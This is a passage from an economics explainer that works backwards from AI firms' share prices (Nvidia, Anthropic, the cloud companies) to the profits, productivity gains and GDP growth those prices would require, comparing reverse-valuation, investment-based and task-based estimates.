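| Rises by 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

At γ = 4, a researcher who treated the weights as probabilities would report a 3.1% chance if investors feared displacement and a 0.2% chance if they expected to share in the gains. Correcting the weight requires knowing both γ, estimates of which already vary widely, and how investors expect to fare in the singularity. If money would be worthless in some state, that state has no weight in prices, however likely it is.

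Changes in prices are ambiguous in the same way. In Chen's model at p = 1%, raising the probability of a singularity to 1.02% would lift AI shares by a little over 2%, about enough to explain the $440 billion. Raising the household's expected loss of consumption from 25% to 25.3% would do the same, even with the probability unchanged. In the second case, investors don't expect AI firms to earn more. They expect to lose slightly more consumption in a singularity, so they pay more for shares that hedge against that loss.

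### If the price is wrong

Investors may also be mistaken. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models investors who wrongly expect AI capital to earn an extra return of x a year. They want the same total return as before but expect x to supply part of it, so they pay a price that would otherwise make sense only at a lower discount rate. In the invented example, an x of 0.09 percentage points would raise the AI firms' value by about $440 billion. Buyers would expect 8% a year and, if nothing else changed, earn 7.91%.

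The error fades as investors compare their expectations with results. In Caballero's model, the error x after t years is its starting value divided by (1 + ht), where h measures how quickly investors learn at the start. At h = 0.2, half the error is gone after five years. Prices then come down, but the error may already have changed the economy.

High share prices encourage firms to build data centres and other AI capital, because the market values the capital at more than it costs to build. The wealthy owners of that capital save, which eventually lowers interest rates and makes it worthwhile to maintain more capital. Above some threshold, the economy can sustain the larger amount even after the false optimism ends. Rational investors who start with little capital would never reach that threshold, because the high prices are justified only once the capital exists.

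The outcome depends on whether investment crosses the threshold before investors learn too much. If it does, share prices still fall from their peak, but the capital remains and wages end up higher. If investors learn too early, prices crash and the economy gradually returns to where it started. Wages don't fall below their starting level in either case. The burden of the boom falls on the owners of capital, who consume less while it lasts and earn lower returns than they expected.

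Caballero's numbers are illustrative, so they don't show whether the current boom is large enough or will last long enough. The model is also hard to test with interest rates, because in it rates rise during the boom and fall in the long run. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around AI model releases, which Caballero interprets as news about the long run, but a rise in yields would have fit the boom phase equally well.

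If the mechanism is real, a crash in AI shares would not prove that the technology had failed to raise output. Growth could be strong even though buyers at the peak had overpaid, and the excessive prices could even have caused some of that growth.

An implied belief is the expectation that would justify a price under a stated model, whether or not anyone holds it. When the price is wrong, how to interpret the implied belief depends on why. If buyers are too optimistic, it can describe their expectations accurately and still be a bad forecast. At an unchanged discount rate of 8%, the $440 billion corresponds to expected dividend growth of about 4.09% a year instead of 4%. Buyers may expect the higher rate, and growth may still turn out to be 4%.

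If buyers plan to resell, a share price may imply a profit forecast that no investor holds. Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that this can happen when investors disagree and can't bet against a share. Suppose two groups take turns being more optimistic about AI profits. Today's optimists will pay more than they think the dividends are worth, because they expect to sell to the other group when it becomes more optimistic. The price then exceeds everyone's estimate of what the dividends are worth, so the profit forecast inferred from it is higher than even the most optimistic investor's.

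Researchers can't use later returns to distinguish over-optimism from hedging, since both lead to returns below the 8% that investors used to require. Surveys that ask investors what return they expect could help. Someone who holds AI shares as insurance would answer 7.91%, while an over-optimistic buyer would answer 8%. No survey is accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, but for an entire boom the gap between the answers could be several points a year, which is large enough to measure.

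## Working back from a price gain to the profits it requires

Suppose none of these complications applies and the whole $440 billion is news about profits. To value a company, an analyst normally forecasts its profits, chooses a discount rate and calculates a price. In a reverse discounted-cash-flow valuation, the analyst instead starts with the market price, chooses a discount rate and solves for the profits that would justify that price.

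### Steady growth, or ten good years

With constant growth, where the price is next year's payment divided by r − g, the reverse calculation takes one step:

extra profit next year = gain in value × (r − g).

At a discount rate of 8% and growth of 4%, the AI firms' $440 billion gain requires 440 × (0.08 − 0.04), or $17.6 billion, of extra profit next year. That is only 2.2% of the $800 billion that investors already expected. But the extra profit must also grow by 4% a year forever, reaching about $120 billion in the fiftieth year.

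Suppose instead that the new model gives the firms an advantage that lasts N years, earns the same amount each year and then disappears. The required profit is

extra profit per year = gain in value × r/[1 − (1 + r)^(−N)].

For N = 10 this comes to about $65.6 billion a year, nearly four times as much as in the first case.

Few advantages end on a particular date. A multi-stage model allows for a period of high profits followed by a gradual decline. If the extra profit is X for N years and then shrinks by a fraction d every year, its value is

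X × {[1 − (1 + r)^(−N)]/r + (1 + r)^(−N) × (1 − d)/(r + d)}.

If the extra profit holds steady for ten years and then falls 10% a year, X is $48.7 billion. The same formula covers the simpler cases, giving $65.6 billion again if the profit stops after year ten (d = 100%) and $35.2 billion if it stays flat forever (d = 0). The analyst now has to assume a value for d as well as for r and N.

### Residual income

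A third version asks how much a firm earns beyond what its capital should earn anyway. Residual income is the year's profit minus the discount rate times the book value of the firm, which is what its owners' capital is worth in the accounts at the start of the year. The value of the firm is then

value = book value + RI₁/(1 + r) + RI₂/(1 + r)² + …

where RI₁ is next year's residual income, and so on. This gives the same answer as discounting dividends, provided that book value changes only through profits and payments to or from owners, and that it grows more slowly than the discount rate in the long run.

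Suppose the AI firms have a book value of $4 trillion that grows by 4% a year. To pay out $800 billion next year and add $160 billion to their capital, they must earn $960 billion. At a discount rate of 8%, investors require $320 billion on that capital, which leaves $640 billion of residual income. If residual income also grows by 4% a year forever, its present value is $640 billion divided by 0.04 (the discount rate minus the growth rate), or $16 trillion. Adding the book value gives $20 trillion.

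So four fifths of the firms' value depends on their continuing to earn more than investors require. If residual income shrank by 10% a year instead of growing, it would be worth 640/0.18, or $3.6 trillion, and the firms would be worth $7.6 trillion. Their value here depends far more on how long their competitive advantage lasts than on next year's profit.

In a residual income model, extra profit adds to shareholder value only if it exceeds the cost of the capital used to earn it. CFA Institute's *Repricing the AI Narrative* (2026), an opinion post for financial analysts, applies this test to AI spending. If the AI firms had to put $200 billion into new data centres to earn their $440 billion gain, their profit next year would have to rise by the original $17.6 billion plus 8% of $200 billion, or $33.6 billion.

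Book value understates capital at companies that immediately expense the cost of training AI models. This doesn't distort the calculated value of the company, because a lower book value today is offset by higher residual income later. But some of what looks like an exceptional return is the ordinary return on capital missing from the accounts.

### Why one price cannot settle the answer

The table shows the extra profit required next year, in billions of dollars, for the same $440 billion gain.

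| How long the extra profit lasts | 8% discount rate, flat | 8%, growing by 4% a year | 10% discount rate, flat | 10%, growing by 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 110.2 | 102.3 | 116.1 | 108.0 |
| 10 years | 65.6 | 56.0 | 71.6 | 61.5 |
| 20 years | 44.8 | 33.2 | 51.7 | 39.2 |
| Forever | 35.2 | 17.6 | 44.0 | 26.4 |

The choice of growth rate and discount rate barely affects the required profits if the advantage lasts five years, but changes them by a factor of 2.5 if it lasts forever.

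A price is one number, so it can determine only one unknown. Even if an analyst knew that next year's extra profit would be $44 billion, they could not work out from the price what investors expected after that. An extra $44 billion a year forever would justify the gain at a 10% discount rate. At 8%, so would $44 billion a year for 21 years, or profits that start at $44 billion and grow by 4% a year for between 13 and 14 years. Analysts' forecasts can help estimate the first few years of profits, and bond yields can help estimate part of the discount rate, but how many years the advantage will last is usually a guess.

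### Investment, new shares and temporary booms

The $17.6 billion is money the firms could pay to their owners. Reported profit has to be higher if they must reinvest some of it to grow. To grow at rate g when new capital earns a return of k, a firm must reinvest a fraction g/k of its profit. If k is 20%, the AI firms reinvest a fifth of their profit, and the required profit rises to $22 billion. If k is 10%, it rises to $29.3 billion. If k is 8%, the same as the discount rate, it rises to $35.2 billion. The firms would need that same profit with no growth at all, because growth that earns only the discount rate adds nothing to the price.

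Current capital spending can be a bad guide to how much a firm will need to invest. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026. Damodaran (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* that neither its capital spending nor its debt showed a substantial investment in computing power, although it had committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing in future years. Singh put its infrastructure commitments at nearly $901 billion in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* An analyst who subtracted only this year's capital spending would miss most of these commitments.

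New shares reduce the portion of profits that existing owners receive. If the AI firms pay employees partly in shares and the number of shares grows by 1% a year, profit per share grows only about 3% when total profit grows 4%. The $440 billion gain then requires about $22 billion in profit next year instead of $17.6 billion.

Shares that a company has promised but not yet issued cause a similar problem. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed that day at about $97, and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reported a value of $1.3 trillion. The price fell 13% while the reported value fell by over a third, so the two values must rest on different share counts, about 18 billion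 and 13.4 billion. Annual earnings of $100 billion would be $7.50 per share on the lower count and $5.60 on the higher one.

The largest errors come from treating a boom as permanent. Suppose customers are rushing to build data centres, and their orders bring the AI firms an extra $65.6 billion in profit a year for three years. Discounted at 8%, those profits are worth $169 billion. An analyst who saw the first $65.6 billion and assumed it would grow by 4% a year forever would value the profits at $1.64 trillion.

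### Nvidia in December 2026

Nvidia sells the chips that most of those data centres use, so its profits depend heavily on how long the building continues. During trading on 4 December 2026, its shares were down 9.14% at $136.81, according to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026). They closed down 7.81%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The closing price was therefore about $138.80, and the company was worth about $3.35 trillion.

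Nvidia had reported on 17 November that it earned $65.3 billion in the three months to 25 October, twice as much as a year earlier. That is $261 billion a year, so the shares cost 12.8 times annualized earnings.

The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.02% on 4 December, so the 8% discount rate in the invented example would leave a risk premium of only three percentage points. That seems low for a single chipmaker, and investors probably require something closer to 10%. If Nvidia paid out all its profits, starting with $261 billion next year, those profits would have to grow by 2.2% a year forever to justify its price at a 10% discount rate, or by 0.2% a year at 8%.

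Neither figure looks demanding for a company whose revenue has just doubled. But Nvidia returned only $28.1 billion to shareholders during the quarter, or 43% of its profit. If shareholders never benefited from the rest, the growth required at 10% would be 6.6% a year forever, which is faster than almost any economy grows. The growth required is in between, because shareholders still own the cash and investments Nvidia keeps.

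Constant growth is also an odd assumption for a firm in the middle of an investment boom. The next table assumes that the boom lasts four more years, and that profits then settle at a new level and grow from there by 3% a year. It again treats all profit as available to shareholders.

| Yearly profit during the boom | Profit required in year 5, at 8% | Profit required in year 5, at 10% |
|---|---|---|
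| $261 billion (the current rate) | $169 billion | $258 billion |
| $400 billion | $138 billion | $213 billion |
| $600 billion | $93 billion | $148 billion |

A year earlier, Nvidia was earning at a rate of $128 billion a year. At a 10% discount rate, even if Nvidia earned $600 billion a year for four years, its profits afterward would have to stay above that earlier level to justify the price. The price is consistent with a large fall in profits once the building slows, but not with a return to what Nvidia earned before 2025.

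Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter is a reason not to assume its recent growth will continue. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion, a gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of what it sells, as a share of revenue) of 71 to 72%, and operating expenses of about $11 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Operating profit would then be about $82 billion, up from $77.5 billion. But the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so profit per week would fall slightly. The forecast could be too low because Nvidia excluded any sales of data-centre processors to China. Nvidia also raised its commitments to buy from suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, and it could lose a lot of money on these if customers stopped building data centres.

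Some of the low price is unrelated to demand for AI. According to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), the shares fell on 4 December after a report that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late, and a day after senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang. If investors now require a 12% return because they worry about the company's management, the price implies profit growth of 4.2% a year instead of 2.2%.

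### What the AI laboratories would have to earn

For companies with little or no profit, analysts often start from sales. Brightman (2026), in *Moat or Mirage?*, calculated that in late May 2026 investors valued the leading AI laboratories at roughly 20 to 35 times run-rate revenue, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic was at the low end and OpenAI near the top. If a third of that revenue eventually became profit after tax, an assumption Brightman calls extremely generous, the valuations would equal 61 to 106 times earnings.

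Brightman is a partner at Research Affiliates, an investment firm that owns patents on indexes that don't weight companies by market value. The firm therefore has some interest in doubting expensive shares. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and Brightman declines to call the prices a bubble because the figures are unaudited and the two companies define revenue differently.

At a discount rate of 10%, a company priced at 61 times earnings would have to grow by 8.4% a year forever to justify its price, even if it paid out every dollar it earned, and no company can do that. A multi-stage calculation is more informative. Suppose a laboratory pays nothing out for ten years, issues no new shares, and is then valued at 20 times earnings, like a mature company. To return 10% a year to investors who bought at 61 times earnings, it must increase its earnings almost eightfold, or by 23% a year. If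 they bought at 106 times earnings, the required growth is 30% a year. Both growth rates assume that the laboratory already keeps a third of its revenue as profit.

Brightman regards the main uncertainty as how long those margins can last. Customers who have built their work around one laboratory's models will find it expensive to switch. But leading models usually become economically obsolete within 12 months, often because the same laboratory releases a better one. The cost of developing each replacement is therefore closer to a running expense than a one-time investment, and an analyst should subtract it every year. Suppliers could also raise their prices, and cheaper rivals could force the laboratories to lower theirs.

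Anthropic has since gone public, so it now has a market price and a prospectus. An earlier analysis, PitchBook (2026), used run-rate revenue of $47 billion and a valuation of $965 billion, which gives a sales multiple of 20.5. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $81 billion by October 2026. On that revenue, the multiple at the first day's close was 16 if the company was worth $1.3 trillion, but over 21 on a larger share count that includes promised shares. Private valuations usually include promised shares, so the larger count is probably the fairer comparison, and the multiple may not have fallen.

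PitchBook also worked backwards from the $965 billion and found that it required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, with gross margins of 40 to 50%. Anthropic was projecting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to Wang in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. If it met that projection, revenue would still have to grow by 33 to 52% a year to reach PitchBook's range in 2030.

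Other analysts get very different results for the same company. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reports that the research firm New Constructs argued that a $2 trillion valuation would need profits twice Nvidia's by 2035, and that Anthropic might be worth only $144 billion. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, dismisses the whole exercise, arguing that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics and that nobody knows what the industry will look like in five years. He suspects that the gap between valuations of $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion comes from assuming perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. The growth rate matters less than he suggests. At a discount rate of 10%, the extra half point raises the value by less than 8%, and it would raise it by 50% only at a discount rate of 4.5%. Assumptions about margins and the years of fast growth affect the value much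 more.

His objection is stronger against forecasts than against reverse valuation, which doesn't require the analyst to know the future. Someone who finds that a price requires $345 billion of revenue by 2030 can doubt that revenue will reach that level without having a better estimate. But the $345 billion depends on assumed margins and discount rates, so it is no more certain than they are.

### Higher forecasts and higher multiples

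A share price equals forecast earnings times a multiple, which is what investors pay per dollar of those earnings. Comparing how the forecast and the multiple change gives some evidence about how long investors expect extra profits to last. Before the hypothetical release, the AI firms were valued at 25 times next year's forecast profit of $800 billion. The table shows three streams of extra profit, each with a present value of $440 billion at an 8% discount rate.

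| Extra profit | Forecast for next year | Multiple after the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $17.6 billion next year, growing by 4% forever | $817.6 billion | 25.0 |
| $65.6 billion a year for ten years | $865.6 billion | 23.6 |
| Nothing for ten years, then $38 billion, growing by 4% forever | $800 billion | 25.55 |

If the forecast rises by 2.2% and the multiple stays the same, investors expect the improvement to last as long as the profits they were already counting on. If the forecast rises by 8.2% but the price by only 2.2%, the multiple falls, because investors expect much of the new profit to be temporary. A higher multiple with an unchanged forecast suggests that investors expect the extra profits to come later or last longer, but it could also just reflect a slightly lower discount rate.

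By this reasoning, Nvidia's multiple of about 13 suggests that investors expect its profits to level off or fall after the boom. Anthropic's first-day value of $1.3 trillion would have been 48 times earnings at a one-third margin, which implies that investors expect many years of fast growth. But this comparison uses profits that Nvidia has already reported and profits that Anthropic may never earn, and it ignores differences in risk.

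Large one-day moves often come almost entirely from the multiple. On 23 November, the day Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive after resigning earlier in the month, the company gained more than $1.1 trillion in value during trading, according to a post on X reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia adds $1.1 trillion in a single session, a stock market first* (2026). Nvidia reported no new earnings that day, having published its results six days earlier. Its annualized profit was $261 billion, so the gain added about four to the multiple. Investors may have expected Nvidia to stay ahead of its competitors for longer under Huang, or they may have required a lower return because the company seemed less risky. In either case, their expectations for AI as a whole could have stayed the same.

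## From company profits to productivity and GDP

To justify the $440 billion gain, the AI firms must earn an extra $17.6 billion next year if the extra profit then grows by 4% forever, or an extra $65.6 billion a year if it lasts only ten years. To get from this one group's profits to the output of the whole economy, we have to subtract any profits other companies lose, leave out production in other countries, and add the income that goes to workers.

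### From extra profit to extra output

Roughly a third of the income from US production goes to the owners of capital, and the rest goes to workers. If AI raises output without changing this split, every extra dollar of capital income comes with two extra dollars of wages, so

extra output = extra capital income/capital share.

The $17.6 billion then becomes $52.8 billion, or 0.17% of a US GDP of $31.5 trillion. The $65.6 billion becomes $197 billion, or 0.62%. Both figures are increases in the level of output, not its yearly growth rate. The 0.17% stays constant if GDP in dollars grows by 4% a year, as the extra profit does in that case. In the other case the extra profit does not grow, so the 0.62% shrinks to 0.44% by the tenth year and disappears after that.

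This assumes that no other company loses profit. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis in which companies with large new AI bills cut their spending on other software and technology. That mostly moves spending around and has little effect on GDP. Falls in software companies' share prices on the day of a release would give a rough idea of how much profit investors expect them to lose.

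The calculation also assumes that the AI firms earn everything in the United States. US GDP includes what American firms produce at home for foreign customers, but not what their subsidiaries produce abroad or what foreign chipmakers earn. The table shows the effect of two hypothetical deductions.

| | Profit grows by 4% forever | Profit lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit next year | $17.6 billion | $65.6 billion |
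| After removing a quarter taken from other firms | $13.2 billion | $49.2 billion |
| After removing 40% of the rest, earned abroad | $7.9 billion | $29.5 billion |
| Divided by a capital share of one third | $23.8 billion | $88.6 billion |
| Share of US GDP | 0.08% | 0.28% |

Comparing the profits with world output is often easier because it doesn't require working out where the firms earned them. The world economy is roughly four times the size of the US economy, so the original range becomes about 0.04% to 0.16%.

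The capital share is the least certain number in the calculation. The usual figure of one third includes depreciation, interest, rent and taxes, while the $17.6 billion is what shareholders can keep. If shareholders' profits are a tenth of output, the multiplier is ten instead of three, and the range becomes 0.56% to 2.1%. But AI could also change how income is split between capital and labor. If capital's share rose from 33.33% to 33.39%, its owners would receive an extra $17.6 billion without any increase in output.

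### Goldman Sachs's comparison

Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026) works in the opposite direction. It starts with a forecast of productivity, calculates how much extra income will go to the owners of US companies, and compares the present value of that income with the increase in AI-related companies' market value. The baseline present value is about $9 trillion, while the market value of AI-related companies rose by about $27 trillion between November 2022 and July 2026.

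| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in market value since November 2022 | $19 trillion | $27 trillion |
| Present value of AI capital income | $8 trillion | $9 trillion |
| Gain divided by present value | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The $8 trillion estimate comes from a note by Joseph Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs, which gave a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion, according to Fortune (2025). It is based on a forecast that AI will add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. Lichtenberg (2025) explains in *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* that this would eventually raise both GDP and company earnings by about 15%. Zhao (2025) adds in *Is the market overestimating AI?* that this holds only if AI does not permanently put people out of work and profits keep their present share of the economy.

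Share prices should rise by less than 15%, because the extra profits take ten years to arrive in full. With the invented example's 8% discount rate and 4% growth rate, and with the benefits arriving evenly over the decade, they would rise by 12.7%. A gain of $9 trillion is 12.7% of a stock market worth $71 trillion. For a gain of $27 trillion to be 12.7%, the market would have to be worth $212 trillion, far more than all US shares combined.

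The comparison favors AI companies in one respect, because the $9 trillion covers extra capital income at all US companies, including banks and retailers that use AI, while the $27 trillion covers only companies involved in the AI boom.

Goldman Sachs suspects that investors are committing what it calls the "fallacy of aggregation". Each company's valuation can look reasonable on its own, while all of them together require more profit than the economy can supply. Suppose five AI labs compete for the same customers, and investors value each as if it will win 30% of the market. Any one of them might, but the five assumed shares add up to 150%.

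The same thing can happen along the supply chain. If customers will eventually pay $1 trillion a year for AI services, that money has to cover all the costs and profits of the laboratory that built the model, the cloud company that runs it and the chip designer that supplied the cloud company. The chip designer's high margins raise the other two companies' costs. An investor who extrapolates from all three companies' best recent years will count some of the money twice.

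### What would close the gap

Part of the $27 trillion gain is unrelated to AI. The largest cloud companies also sell advertising, office software and groceries, and Goldman Sachs acknowledges that these businesses may have driven some of the gain. Shares also tend to rise without any news, because investors require a return. A company that pays no dividend and has a required annual return of 8% should gain about 32% over the period. If AI-related companies had been worth $12 trillion in November 2022, a 32% rise would explain almost $4 trillion of the gain.

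These corrections are unlikely to be enough. By November 2025, chip companies and private AI labs alone had gained more than $8 trillion, and their gains are easier to attribute to AI. If a third of the $27 trillion had other causes, the remaining $18 trillion would still be twice the baseline estimate and close to the top of Goldman Sachs's 2025 range.

Faster productivity growth could close the whole gap, but it would have to be about 4.5 percentage points a year for ten years instead of 1.5. The gap could also close if capital received a larger share of the extra output. If capital normally receives a third, tripling its income from the same productivity gain would leave none of the extra output for workers. Goldman Sachs considers a larger share of profits for AI companies the most credible argument for high prices, though it warns that competition could erode those profits.

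investingLive (2025) reports that the $8 trillion leaves out cross-border profits, new sources of profit, and any breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence. Foreign profits seem to me the most important of these omissions. If the rest of the world had the same productivity gain as the United States, the worldwide present value would be roughly four times as large, or $36 trillion on the 2026 estimate. American companies would not get all of it, and many countries will adopt AI more slowly. But American chip designers, cloud companies and laboratories sell to the whole world, so comparing their value with US capital income alone makes them look more overpriced than they are.

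Goldman Sachs finds that profit forecasts have kept up with share prices this year, so multiples have not risen. It therefore worries more about an "earnings bubble" than a "valuation bubble". When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, the chip designer books its profit at once, while the cloud company spreads the cost over several years. Total reported profits rise during an investment boom even if the chips never earn anything, then fall when spending slows but depreciation continues.

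History gives little guidance on when stock prices should reflect productivity. In an older article, Goldman Sachs found that productivity growth over five-year periods explained only 1% of the variation in the S&P 500's returns over the same periods. Investors seem to have priced in electricity after it had raised productivity, but they priced in computers and the internet while those technologies were still raising it.

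### What AI investment implies

Wachter and Wachter infer productivity from companies' investment instead of the value of their shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in capital in 2022. Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027. That total includes the companies' forecasts for 2026 and Wachter and Wachter's own estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027. If managers are not wasting the money, they must expect AI capital to become much more productive.

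The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output is

Y = z^(1 − α) × K^α,

where K is the sector's capital, z is its productivity and α is the capital share, again one third. A company keeps investing until the last dollar of capital earns just enough to cover the required return r and the yearly depreciation δ:

α × (z/K)^(1 − α) = r + δ.

If r and δ stay the same, z/K must stay the same. A company that wants 2.7 times as much capital must therefore believe that z has risen to 2.7 times its previous level. The required return cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on an estimate of it.

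To find how much capital the companies want, Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year, and that before the boom the companies only replaced what wore out. Investment of $155 billion then implies an initial capital stock of 155/0.25, or $620 billion. Suppose the companies raise it to $1,667 billion in the first year and maintain it for the next three:

- replacing the first year's depreciation costs $155 billion
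- the expansion costs $1,047 billion
- three more years of depreciation at the new size cost $1,250 billion

The total is $2.45 trillion, which matches the data. Capital has grown by a factor of 1,667/620, or 2.7, so productivity, z, must have grown by the same factor. Because the formula raises z to the power of two thirds, output rises by only 93% until the extra capital is in place. That 93% is the increase in total factor productivity as it is usually defined.

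The factor of 2.7 depends on assumptions about depreciation and the timing of spending. It falls to 2.2 if AI equipment and buildings lose only 15% of their value a year on average. Actual spending is concentrated towards the end of the four years, which leaves less time for depreciation. In Wachter and Wachter's slides, this raises the factor to between 3.4 and 5.0.

### Growth by 2030

In the model, multiplying the AI sector's productivity by 2.7 adds only about 5% to GDP, because the sector produces 3.1% of output before the boom.

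Wachter and Wachter then allow for further booms of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030, because 50% reflects the most uncertainty about whether a boom will happen. This gives three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
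| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

The probability-weighted average is about 26%. The paper's abstract gives 58 percentage points for the top scenario, but its introduction gives about 40. The detailed results support 58, and three 2.7-fold booms applied to 3.1% of the economy give about the same number. The 40 may mistakenly refer to the AI sector's share of output, which is 38.7%.

The scenarios also differ in how much companies keep investing. In the moderate scenario, yearly investment falls from $1.09 trillion in 2027 to $441 billion, because companies only have to replace old equipment. Investment settles at about $1.2 trillion a year in the transformative scenario and $3.2 trillion in the singularity scenario. Goldman Sachs extrapolates from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales and gets AI investment of $1.6 trillion in 2031, so Wall Street analysts already seem to be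 assuming at least one more boom.

These GDP figures use the same division by one third as the invented example. Wachter and Wachter estimate the AI sector's output from its capital instead of measuring it directly. They assume that the sector's $620 billion of capital must earn 40% a year (a 15% return plus 25% depreciation), which gives $248 billion of capital income. Dividing that by one third gives output of $744 billion, or 3.1% of the total.

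But data centres employ few people, so capital probably receives much more than a third of what they produce. If capital's share were two thirds, the sector's initial output would be $372 billion, and the moderate scenario would add about 2.7% to GDP instead of 5.4%. The 2.7-fold rise in productivity would not change.

Some of the extra output in the scenarios will probably appear in other countries' GDP, because some of the investment is made outside the United States. Wachter and Wachter divide the five companies' worldwide investment by US GDP and get 2.4% for 2026. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment in the United States at 1.8% of GDP that year, though the definitions differ.

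### A boom probability from the dividend yield

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter turn to share prices. In May 2026, companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends worth 1.06% of their share prices. To get the required return after inflation, Wachter and Wachter add a 5% risk premium to the 2.7% yield on 30-year inflation-protected bonds and round the result to 8%. Rearranging the constant-growth formula gives

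growth = 8% − 1.06% ≈ 7%.

They attribute all of this growth to AI booms. A boom multiplies productivity by 2.7, which is an increase of 169%. If booms arrive with probability p each year, average growth is p × 169%, and

p = 7%/169% ≈ 4%.

At this rate, there is a 44% chance of no boom between 2030 and 2050. In the moderate scenario, AI adds 30% to GDP by 2050 on average, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between 5% and 58%. In the singularity scenario, the average is 231%.

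The 4% is much less reliable than the 2.7. It depends heavily on the assumed required return.

| Required return after inflation | Implied dividend growth | Implied yearly chance of a boom |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.9% | 4.1% |
| 6% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| 4% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Counting share buybacks also lowers the estimate. Wachter and Wachter treat dividends as shareholders' only payouts, but companies also return cash by buying their own shares. If buybacks came to another 1.5% of market value a year, total payouts would have to grow by only 5.4%, which implies a 3.2% chance of a boom.

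A more basic problem is that the method would have predicted a substantial chance of an AI boom before there was much AI. In the mid-2010s, the S&P 500's dividend yield was about 2% and long-term real interest rates were around 1%. Adding the same 5% premium gives a required return of 6%, which implies dividend growth of 4% and a 2.4% yearly chance of a boom. More than half of the 4% may therefore reflect ordinary growth, buybacks or an overestimated risk premium.

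### Interest rates and the equity premium

Wachter and Wachter also calculate how a 4% yearly chance of a boom affects interest rates and risk premiums. Here they assume that investors are moderately risk-averse (γ = 3) and that the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is one. The effect depends on how large the AI sector has become, because a boom in a small sector adds little to total consumption.

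| Size of the AI sector | Riskless rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No booms possible | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| 8% of output (moderate) | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| 19% of output (transformative) | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| 39% of output (singularity) | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| The whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

The abstract reports a rise of about three percentage points in the equity premium, but this occurs only in the last row. If the AI sector stays at its 2030 size, the premium rises by 0.03 to 0.61 points. Using the three-point figure to interpret today's share prices therefore means applying a result for an economy that consists entirely of AI.

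The premium rises because shares pay off best after a boom, when people are already rich. This is the reverse of the hedging case in Chen's model.

This part of the model also conflicts with the dividend calculation, in which Wachter and Wachter used the level of the market to estimate the chance of a boom. When the elasticity is one, the effects of faster growth and higher discount rates cancel out, as they did in the Ramsey example with γ = 1. The whole economy is therefore always worth 49.5 times yearly consumption, whether the chance of a boom is zero or 4%, so the level of the market can't be used to estimate that chance.

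### Estimates from tasks

Another approach ignores financial markets and starts with the work people do. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of a result known as Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

If AI took over or assisted with tasks that account for 5% of GDP and cut their cost by 14%, productivity would rise by 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7%. These inputs are illustrative, but the result is close to the ten-year gain that Wachter and Wachter cite from Acemoglu's 2024 working paper. AI could be very useful for individual tasks and still have a small effect on the economy if it can do only a few tasks profitably.

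Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied the same formula using their own reading of the evidence on exposure and cost savings. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's result. When they instead compared AI with earlier technological revolutions, they estimated 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

### Why the answers differ so much

| Method | Estimated gain | Period |
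|---|---|---|
| Tasks, Acemoglu | 0.7% in total factor productivity | Ten years |
| Tasks, Aghion and Bunel | 7% in total factor productivity | Ten years |
| Productivity forecast, Goldman Sachs | 15% in GDP | Ten years |
| Investment, Wachter and Wachter | 5.4%, 19.7% or 58.2% in GDP | By 2030 |
| The $27 trillion gain, with Goldman Sachs's other assumptions | 45% in GDP | Ten years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. GDP rises by more than total factor productivity because companies respond to higher productivity by adding capital. Wachter and Wachter describe their moderate scenario as an order of magnitude above task-based estimates. But before any capital is added, their first boom raises output by 93% of 3.1%, or 2.9%, which is about four times Acemoglu's figure and less than half of Aghion and Bunel's.

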